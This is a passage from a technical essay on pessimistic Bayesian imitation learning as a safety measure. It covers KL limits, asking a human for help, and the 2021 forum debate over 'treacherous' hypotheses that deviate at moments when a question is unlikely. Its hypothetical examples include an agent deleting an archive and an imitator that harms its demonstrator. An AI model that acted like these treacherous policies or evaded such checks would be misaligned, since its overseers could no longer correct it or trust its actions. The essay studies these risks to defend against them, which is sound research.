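Trained networks match the Bayesian ideal better on small artificial tasks. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) finds that transformers mostly move between two Bayesian predictors, one with a prior over only the training tasks and one with a prior over the whole family those tasks came from. The two predictors differ most on unfamiliar tasks, to which the narrower prior may give no weight.

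*When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) describes a case where departing from the Bayesian ideal helps. The researchers trained transformers on linear problems whose solutions all pointed within a certain angle of one direction. The Bayesian optimum for that training data rules out every direction outside that range, so when a new problem's solution lies outside it, the optimum can only choose the nearest direction within it. The trained transformers did better on such problems because they had failed to fit the Bayesian solution and still allowed for directions it excluded. A trained network can therefore give unfamiliar possibilities more weight than the ideal predictor does, as well as less.

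Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, give a general reason why results in unfamiliar situations might vary so much. If a predictor's total expected loss is within $\eta$ bits of the Bayes mixture's, its extra squared error is at most about $0.7\,\eta$ when averaged over sources in proportion to their prior weights. But for a single source with prior weight $w$, the extra error can be as large as $\eta/w$, up to a constant factor. Under the universal prior, this limit grows as $2^K$, where $K$ is the source's Kolmogorov complexity.

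The proof uses histories to which the mixture assigns very low probability. Suppose a certain opening has a probability of one in a billion, and the network is allowed 0.01 bits of extra loss on average. After that opening, the network could replace its next ten million yes-or-no predictions with coin flips. Each replacement adds at most one bit, and only in one sequence out of a billion, so the expected extra loss is at most 0.01 bits. Li and Teng show that such predictors exist, but this doesn't mean that training finds them. They used AI tools to develop and draft the proofs, which they say they have checked.

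The same reasoning applies to the weight on unseen actions. Suppose the flood alarm sounds in one in a million sequences, and when it does, the ideal mixture gives deleting the archive a probability of $2^{-30}$. A network's loss would be about a trillionth of a bit higher if it gave that action a probability of $2^{-1000}$, and about 15 billionths of a bit higher if it gave it 1 per cent. No developer could detect either difference in the training loss. Yet a policy that always deletes the archive would diverge from the first network by 693 nats and from the second by only 4.6.

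A network trained on finite data may also fall short of the theorem's minimum probability. Li and Teng note that a predictor trained on a finite sample may give zero probability to an event that the sample happens to lack. A softmax output prevents an exact zero, but it allows probabilities far below the minimum.

A developer can check how much probability a network gives a particular action, which nobody can do for the universal prior. The developer describes the flood to the network, supplies the command that deletes the archive, and reads the probability the network gives each token in the command. This check covers only the situations and actions that somebody thinks to try, and an optimiser may find others that nobody tested.

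## An imitator that discounts disputed actions and asks for help

A Bayes mixture averages its hypotheses' predictions, so it gives the clerk's walkout some probability even if only one hypothesis predicts it. If the imitator instead used the lowest probability that any hypothesis gives an action, adding a hypothesis could lower that action's probability but never raise it.

With a broad class of hypotheses, the minimum over all of them would be zero for nearly every action, because some hypothesis rules out each one. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, therefore take the minimum only over the better-supported hypotheses. Their imitator ranks the hypotheses by posterior weight. It keeps the one in $n$th place, $\nu_n$, if its weight is at least a fraction α of the total weight of the hypotheses down to and including it:

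$$w(\nu_n\mid h)\;\ge\;\alpha\sum_{m\le n}w(\nu_m\mid h).$$

The imitator then gives each action the lowest probability that any kept hypothesis gives it. If the kept hypotheses disagree, these probabilities sum to less than one. With the remaining probability, the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose the action for that step. Cohen and his later co-authors call this a pessimistic imitator.

The worker either replies to a message or forwards it. If the imitator keeps both the hypothesis that the worker replies nine times in ten and the hypothesis that the worker replies half the time, the lowest probability is 0.5 for replying and 0.1 for forwarding. The imitator therefore replies half the time, forwards one message in ten, and asks the worker about the other 40 per cent.

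### The clerk and the alarm again

The flood alarm sounds after 1,000 answered letters. By then, A ("always") has 98.9 per cent of the weight, B ("bolts" at the first alarm) has 1.1 per cent, and D ("drops a few") has 0.0004 per cent.

| | Bayes mixture | Pessimistic, α = 0.001 | Pessimistic, α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses it uses | A, B and D | A and B | A |
| Chance it answers the letter | 98.9% | 0 | 100% |
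| Chance it leaves the letter | 1.1% | 0 | 0 |
| Chance it asks the clerk | 0 | 100% | 0 |

With α at 0.001, the imitator keeps A and B. On an ordinary day they agree, so it answers letters without asking. When the alarm sounds, A rules out leaving and B rules out answering, so the imitator has to ask the clerk. If he answers the letter, B loses all of its weight, and if he walks out, A loses all of its weight, so the imitator needs to ask only once.

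With α at 0.05, B's 1.1 per cent is too little to count, so the imitator answers the letter without asking. That saves the clerk an interruption if A is true, but if B is true, the imitator has done something the clerk would never do.

The imitator updates its weights only on actions the demonstrator chose, so it can't raise its weight on A by acting on A itself.

The mathematics assumes that the demonstrator responds within the same step. In a real flood the clerk may be out of reach, and waiting for him leaves the letter unanswered.

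### Keeping the true policy in the set

The method protects against an action the demonstrator would never take, but only while his true policy is among the kept hypotheses. That requires the true policy to be in the class, with some prior weight $w$. If α is also less than $\delta w$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the imitator keeps the true policy at every step.

We can see why from how the weight moves. Write μ for the true policy and ξ for the Bayes mixture. When the demonstrator takes action $a$, Bayes' rule changes the weight of μ from $w$ to $w\,\mu(a)/\xi(a)$. Averaged over the actions he might take, the inverse of the new weight is

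$$\sum_a \mu(a)\,\frac{\xi(a)}{w\,\mu(a)}\;\le\;\frac{1}{w},$$

so the inverse weight never rises on average. A positive quantity with this property has a chance of at most δ of ever reaching $1/\delta$ times its starting value. With probability at least $1-\delta$, then, the true policy's weight never falls below $\delta w$. That is more than α, and the total in the test for keeping a hypothesis is at most 1, so the true policy always passes.

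Suppose the clerk is really D, who leaves one letter in a hundred unanswered, and α is 0.001. While he demonstrates, the imitator drops D only if he answers all of the first 458 letters, which has a chance of 1.0 per cent. The theorem's upper limit on this chance is α divided by D's prior weight of 0.09, or 1.1 per cent, which is close to the actual chance.

While the true policy is in the set, the imitator itself is never more likely to choose an action than the demonstrator is. The total probability of an action can still be higher, because the demonstrator may choose the same action when asked. If "nine in ten" is true of the worker, the imitator forwards 10 per cent of messages itself and asks about 40 per cent. The worker forwards a tenth of those, which brings the total to 14 per cent instead of 10. In general, an imitator that asks with probability θ multiplies an action's probability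 by at most $1+\theta$. For an action the demonstrator never takes, the total is zero.

### A KL limit that the policy can't exploit

Cohen and colleagues propose using this imitator as the reference for reinforcement learning. Since the pessimistic imitator's probability, $\nu_\alpha$, is never above the demonstrator's, using it as the reference in place of the demonstrator can only increase the KL divergence:

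$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\nu_\alpha)\;\ge\;\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\mu).$$

Every policy within 20 nats of the pessimistic imitator is therefore within 20 nats of the demonstrator too. If the clerk would never delete the archive, no reward can make such a policy delete it. The switching hypotheses behind Theorem 1 are still in the class, and the imitator may keep some of them, but they can't make deletion more probable because the imitator takes the minimum probability over the hypotheses it keeps.

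The limit rules out a harmful action only if the demonstrator is sufficiently unlikely to take it. If the clerk would delete the archive in one out of 22,026 floods, a limit of 10 nats still allows a policy that deletes it in every flood.

At the alarm, with α set to 0.001, the imitator gives every action zero probability, so any policy that acts has an infinite divergence from it. Cohen and colleagues therefore let the trained policy decline to choose an action, and ideally it would then ask a human. The designer can give a score of zero to any history that ends this way, which encourages the policy to act whenever the limit permits.

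The 2022 imitator learns only from the demonstrator's choices, while the 2024 definition calculates the weights from the whole history, which includes the trained policy's own actions once training begins. This difference seems to matter because the demonstrator didn't choose those actions, so they could push his true policy out of the set. The 2022 rule avoids this problem because the argument about inverse weights holds no matter who chooses the other actions.

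### How often it asks

An imitator that always asked would be perfectly safe and of no use. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the questions become rarer. If $\theta_t$ is the probability of asking at step $t$ and $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of possible actions, then

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\theta_t^3\Big]\;\le\;\frac{|\mathcal A|}{\alpha^{3}}\Big(\frac{24}{w}+12\Big).$$

The imitator asks for help because the top hypotheses disagree, so the demonstrator's choice is evidence against some of them. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda show that the weighted average of the top hypotheses converges to the truth. A hypothesis with at least a fraction α of the weight in that average can't stay far from the truth for long without keeping the average away from the truth too.

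The imitator can ask infinitely many questions even if the cubes of its probabilities of asking have a finite sum. If the probability of asking at step $t$ were $1/\sqrt t$, the cubes would sum to about 2.6, but the imitator would ask about 2,000 questions in the first million steps and 63,000 in the first billion.

The limit can also be extremely loose. For the clerk, with two actions, α at 0.001 and A true, the limit is about 77 billion, although a single question resolves the flood. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda call the dependence on α "unfortunate" and don't know whether a better proof could remove it.

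The bound on questions also limits how differently events can unfold. Relative to its probability under the demonstrator, the probability of a course of events under the imitator grows by a factor of at most $1+\theta_t$ at each step, so after $t$ steps the logarithm of the ratio is at most the sum of the $\theta$s. Given the limit on their cubes, that sum grows no faster than $t^{2/3}$. The KL divergence of the imitator from the demonstrator therefore grows no faster, apart from small corrections for the chance that the true policy drops out, and its average per step tends to zero. Hutter's guarantee for the Bayes mixture bounds the divergence in the opposite order, which allows the mixture to cause events that the demonstrator never would.

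Their last theorem bounds the imitator's probability of causing a bad event that is very unlikely when the demonstrator acts. The bound tends to zero as the demonstrator's probability does, but very slowly. With two actions, α at 0.01, a true policy with half the prior weight and 1,000 steps, the bound is above 1 unless the event's probability under the demonstrator is below about $10^{-21{,}000}$. It therefore places no limit on an event that would happen once in a billion years of the clerk's work. The theorem is much more useful for things he would never do at all, because their probability under the demonstrator is zero.

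The results about events also require the world and the demonstrator to respond to an action in the same way regardless of who chose it. If the clerk's colleagues trust his letters but double-check the machine's, identical letters can lead to different events.

### A simulated travel agency

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda illustrated the imitator with an agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. At each step, the first client asks for a recommendation with probability 1/4 and each of the others with probability 1/16. Otherwise the agent has nothing to do.

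For each request, the agent gives four yes-or-no answers: whether the restaurant should have plenty of vegetarian options, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local specialities, and a look that suits Instagram. She says yes to each with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, depending on the client and the feature. Three clients with four features each make twelve probabilities, so there are $3^{12}$, or 531,441, hypotheses about her. A client quits if the recommendations so far favour some wrong combination of probabilities over the right one by more than 100 to 1. A client who always wants a Michelin star therefore quits after a single recommendation without one.

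With α at $10^{-14}$, the imitator averaged about 487 questions per run over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, and no client quit. About 12,300 of the steps in each run would have involved a request, so it handled roughly 96 per cent of requests alone. The theorem's limit on the number of questions in this case is about $2\times10^{50}$, which suggests the imitator can do far better than anyone has proved.

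In one run, after 1,000 steps, the best-supported hypothesis gave one combination of answers for the second client a probability of 0.22. Another hypothesis the imitator had kept gave it 0.11, so the imitator chose that combination with probability 0.11. It divided the remaining probability between other combinations and asking for help.

This test was easy because the true policy was one of the 531,441 hypotheses, and none of them involved a change of behaviour after a new event. The imitator learned three clients' tastes without offending them, but the simulation did not test how many questions it would ask after a first flood if the class contained every computable reaction to one.

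### How small α has to be for a person

To set α, a designer must estimate $w$, the prior weight of the demonstrator's true policy. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda can offer no general guidance on this. Under the universal prior, a person whose shortest program takes a million bits has a weight of $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$, and a 99.9 per cent guarantee requires α to be about a thousand times smaller than that. With α just below $w$, the limit on the number of questions grows as $1/w^4$, which here is $2^{4{,}000{,}000}$.

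They suggest letting the demonstrator act alone for a while first, then using the resulting posterior as the new prior. Each action that rules out hypotheses holding half of the remaining weight doubles the true policy's weight, so a million such actions would cancel a million bits.

Demonstrations can't recover the bits that describe how the clerk would behave in situations he hasn't met. Suppose these take 500 bits, and a rival hypothesis fits the record equally well but replaces them with a crude default. The rival then has about $2^{500}$ times the weight of the true hypothesis, however long the record is. The imitator is sure to keep the true hypothesis only if α is below $2^{-500}$, and it then also keeps every unrefuted switching version of the rival that adds fewer than 500 bits.

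These include switches at a particular step number. By Hutter's bound, specifying any number up to a trillion takes about 51 bits plus a constant. If the rest of the switch fits in the remaining 450 or so bits, then at each of the first trillion steps the imitator keeps a hypothesis that the clerk falls silent at that step. It therefore has to ask about every letter, because the clerk's answer rules out the hypothesis for that step but not the one for the next. This calculation isn't in either paper, but Cohen, Hutter and Nanda describe a similar extreme case, in which one model disagrees with the truth at step 1, another at step 2, and so on, and the truth gains weight only very slowly.

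A prior that gave almost no weight to such switches would avoid most of these questions, but the designer would again be narrowing the list of hypotheses.

### The debate of 2021

Cohen announced the imitator in a 2021 forum post, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. The title refers to what commenters called treacherous hypotheses, which contain agents with their own aims. These are switching hypotheses in which an agent chooses when the switch happens.

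One commenter described a case similar to the step numbers. There are $N$ equally likely hypotheses about a person, only one of them true, and $N$ decisions that could each be catastrophic. Most of the false hypotheses predict most decisions correctly, but for each decision, at least one false hypothesis predicts the wrong action. Nothing distinguishes the decisions in advance, so the imitator has to ask about all of them. The number of questions grows in proportion to $1/w$, and the commenter thought a real person's $w$ might be below $2^{-10^{14}}$.

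Cohen agreed about the invented case but found it unrealistic. He argued that a large share of wrong hypotheses fails on almost any new observation, so at first the number of questions should depend on the logarithm of $1/w$. If that phase ends, the number should depend on the ratio of the treacherous hypotheses' weight to the true one's. He expected this ratio to be small, because a treacherous hypothesis has to compute the truth and also when to deviate from it, which should take extra code.

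The commenter replied that part of a program isn't always shorter than the whole. The shortest program that produces a person's policy might be a small one that writes a larger program and then runs it, and the small program might contain the treacherous agent. If a model of a person takes a trillion bits, it wouldn't be surprising for a treacherous version to be 100 bits shorter than the intended one. There could then be around $2^{100}$ treacherous hypotheses simpler than the truth, and asking a number of questions proportional to that would be hopeless.

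Cohen also thought that many treacherous hypotheses would deviate at the same valuable moments, so one question would eliminate many of them. The commenter disagreed, answering that a competent agent would choose a moment when a question was unlikely. Cohen's point has some force for agents that choose when to deviate, but plain switching hypotheses involve no such choice. The universal prior contains one for every event that a program can recognise, so their deviations are already spread across many different moments.

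Another commenter sketched a method that needs fewer questions, for a demonstrator who never acts at random and has two possible actions. Suppose the harmful hypotheses have a total prior weight of at most ε, and the true one has at least δ. The imitator acts when the unrefuted hypotheses for one action outweigh those for the other by more than ε, since the harmful ones can't then have decided the outcome, or when all of them agree. Otherwise it asks. While the total weight is well above ε, each question removes about half of it. After that, each question removes at least one hypothesis with a weight of δ or more. The number of questions is therefore roughly

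$$\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}+\frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}.$$

If ε is one in a thousand and δ one in a million, that is about ten questions plus a thousand. The first commenter accepted this for predictable people and guessed that the second term would be squared for people who act partly at random. But he or she thought there was a significant chance that ε/δ is $2^{100}$ or more, and nobody in the discussion had a way to estimate the ratio. The method also assumes that following the harmless hypotheses is always safe, which its proposer found plausible but hadn't proved.

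A third commenter tested the role of α with an example of ten billion equally likely policies. All but the true one behave perfectly until the demonstrator is distracted, when they all take the same action and kill him. Because the weights are equal, the $n$th policy has $1/n$ of the combined weight of the first $n$, so an imitator with an α of $10^{-4}$ keeps only 10,000 policies. The true policy is almost certainly not among them, so the imitator kills the demonstrator without asking for help. With α below $10^{-10}$, it keeps all ten billion, finds that one of them would not take the action, and asks. Cohen confirmed that a small enough α prevents the disaster, and the commenter came to agree that the method works under that condition.

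The method limits only the actions an imitator outputs. Another participant pointed out that running a hypothesis on a computer could also do harm through physical side effects, and Cohen agreed that this was worth noting.

### Versions that a computer could run

The pessimistic imitator is computable if every hypothesis has to be a program that runs in time proportional to the length of its input, but it still has to track an enormous number of programs. In the forum post that introduced the 2024 paper, Cohen and his co-authors call the imitator computationally intractable so far, and according to the paper, no state-of-the-art language model is trained this way.

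A natural substitute is an ensemble, a group of separately trained networks that asks for help when its members disagree. In 2021, a commenter pointed out that networks trained in the same way may share the same mistakes, and that there is little reason to expect one of them to match the true demonstrator, but still thought an ensemble safer than one network. Cohen replied that he claimed a solution only for idealised Bayesian reasoning. In their 2024 paper, Cohen and colleagues call ensembles a possible step in the right direction, but hesitate to recommend them where mistakes could be catastrophic unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers every relevant kind of hypothesis.

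An ensemble would need many networks even if they were independent. If each network adopted one hypothesis about the clerk with probability equal to its weight, ten networks would have a 10 per cent chance of including at least one that adopted B, and it would take more than 400 to reach 99 per cent. For a hypothesis with a weight of $2^{-30}$, it would take billions. Real networks would probably do worse, since the ensembles in Rudner and colleagues' robot tasks were often too confident in unfamiliar states.

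Participants in 2021 suggested other ways to find the missing hypotheses. A developer could start training from many random points, or train a second model to make the opposite prediction and see how much harder that model is to fit. A developer could also train a network on artificial worlds, rewarding it for correct predictions but not for asking questions, so that it learns when to abstain. A critic doubted that artificial worlds could prepare a network for the real one, and thought any capable model could tell the difference.

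### Useful actions that it blocks

Caution also rules out good ideas that no human would have had. AlphaGo's move 37 had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a human. If even one of the hypotheses kept by the pessimistic imitator had given the move zero probability, a policy under a KL limit to that imitator could not have played it without asking for help, and the human expert it asked would probably have chosen a different move.

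When the 2024 paper appeared on the forum, one reader objected that the plan works only until somebody wants an AI to do something they couldn't do themselves. Another replied that if we can extrapolate from past rewards to new situations, we can probably extrapolate from past normal behaviour too. The first reader thought reward can be extrapolated further, because people can recognise a won game of chess or a cure for malaria even when they would not have tried the steps that led to it.

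The objection seems right about individual actions, although the demonstrator can approve an unusual step when the system asks. Including the system's reasons in the question would help, but in the formal version the demonstrator only picks an action. Cohen and colleagues accept this limitation and say they have no route to "A+ performance", only to a system that is moderately better than humans and not catastrophic.

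### Later theory on asking and on caution

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), by Benjamin Plaut, Hanlin Zhu and Stuart Russell, studies how many times a learner must ask for help to stay safe. In each round the learner has some chance of avoiding an irreparable disaster, and it tries to maximise the product of these chances. Because the chances multiply, a learner that is 99.99 per cent safe in each round has only a 37 per cent chance of surviving 10,000 rounds.

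Plaut and co-authors prove that, in general, any learner either keeps asking its mentor for help in a fixed share of rounds or is almost certain to cause a disaster. The exception is when the mentor's policy comes from a class simple enough to learn under the standard theory of online learning. If the learner can also apply what it knows to similar inputs, both the share of rounds in which it asks and its loss compared with the mentor tend to zero. In 2025, Plaut and co-authors extended the positive result to tasks in which actions have lasting and irreversible effects on later situations.

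The assumption about similar inputs helps the learner in the way a narrower prior would help the pessimistic imitator. It lets the learner treat letter 1,048,576 like the letter before it. It is less useful for a first flood, which resembles nothing in the record, so the learner has to ask for help when one occurs.

Yoshua Bengio, Michael Cohen and co-authors applied the same caution to predictions of harm in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024). They proposed a separate guardrail that checks an agent's actions before they are carried out. It looks for a plausible hypothesis about the world under which the action is dangerous, and uses it to bound the true risk instead of averaging the risk over all hypotheses. If hypotheses with 99 per cent of the weight imply that an action is harmless and one with the remaining 1 per cent implies certain disaster, the average risk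 is 1 per cent, but the cautious estimate is 100 per cent and the guardrail blocks the action.

This removes one limitation of imitation, because the guardrail can approve an action no human has taken if the action is safe under every plausible hypothesis. But the designer has to specify what counts as harm, which the pessimistic imitator doesn't require. Both methods depend on finding the plausible hypotheses, including the rare one whose predictions differ from the rest. Bengio and his co-authors list doing this efficiently as one of the problems to solve before anyone could build such a guardrail.
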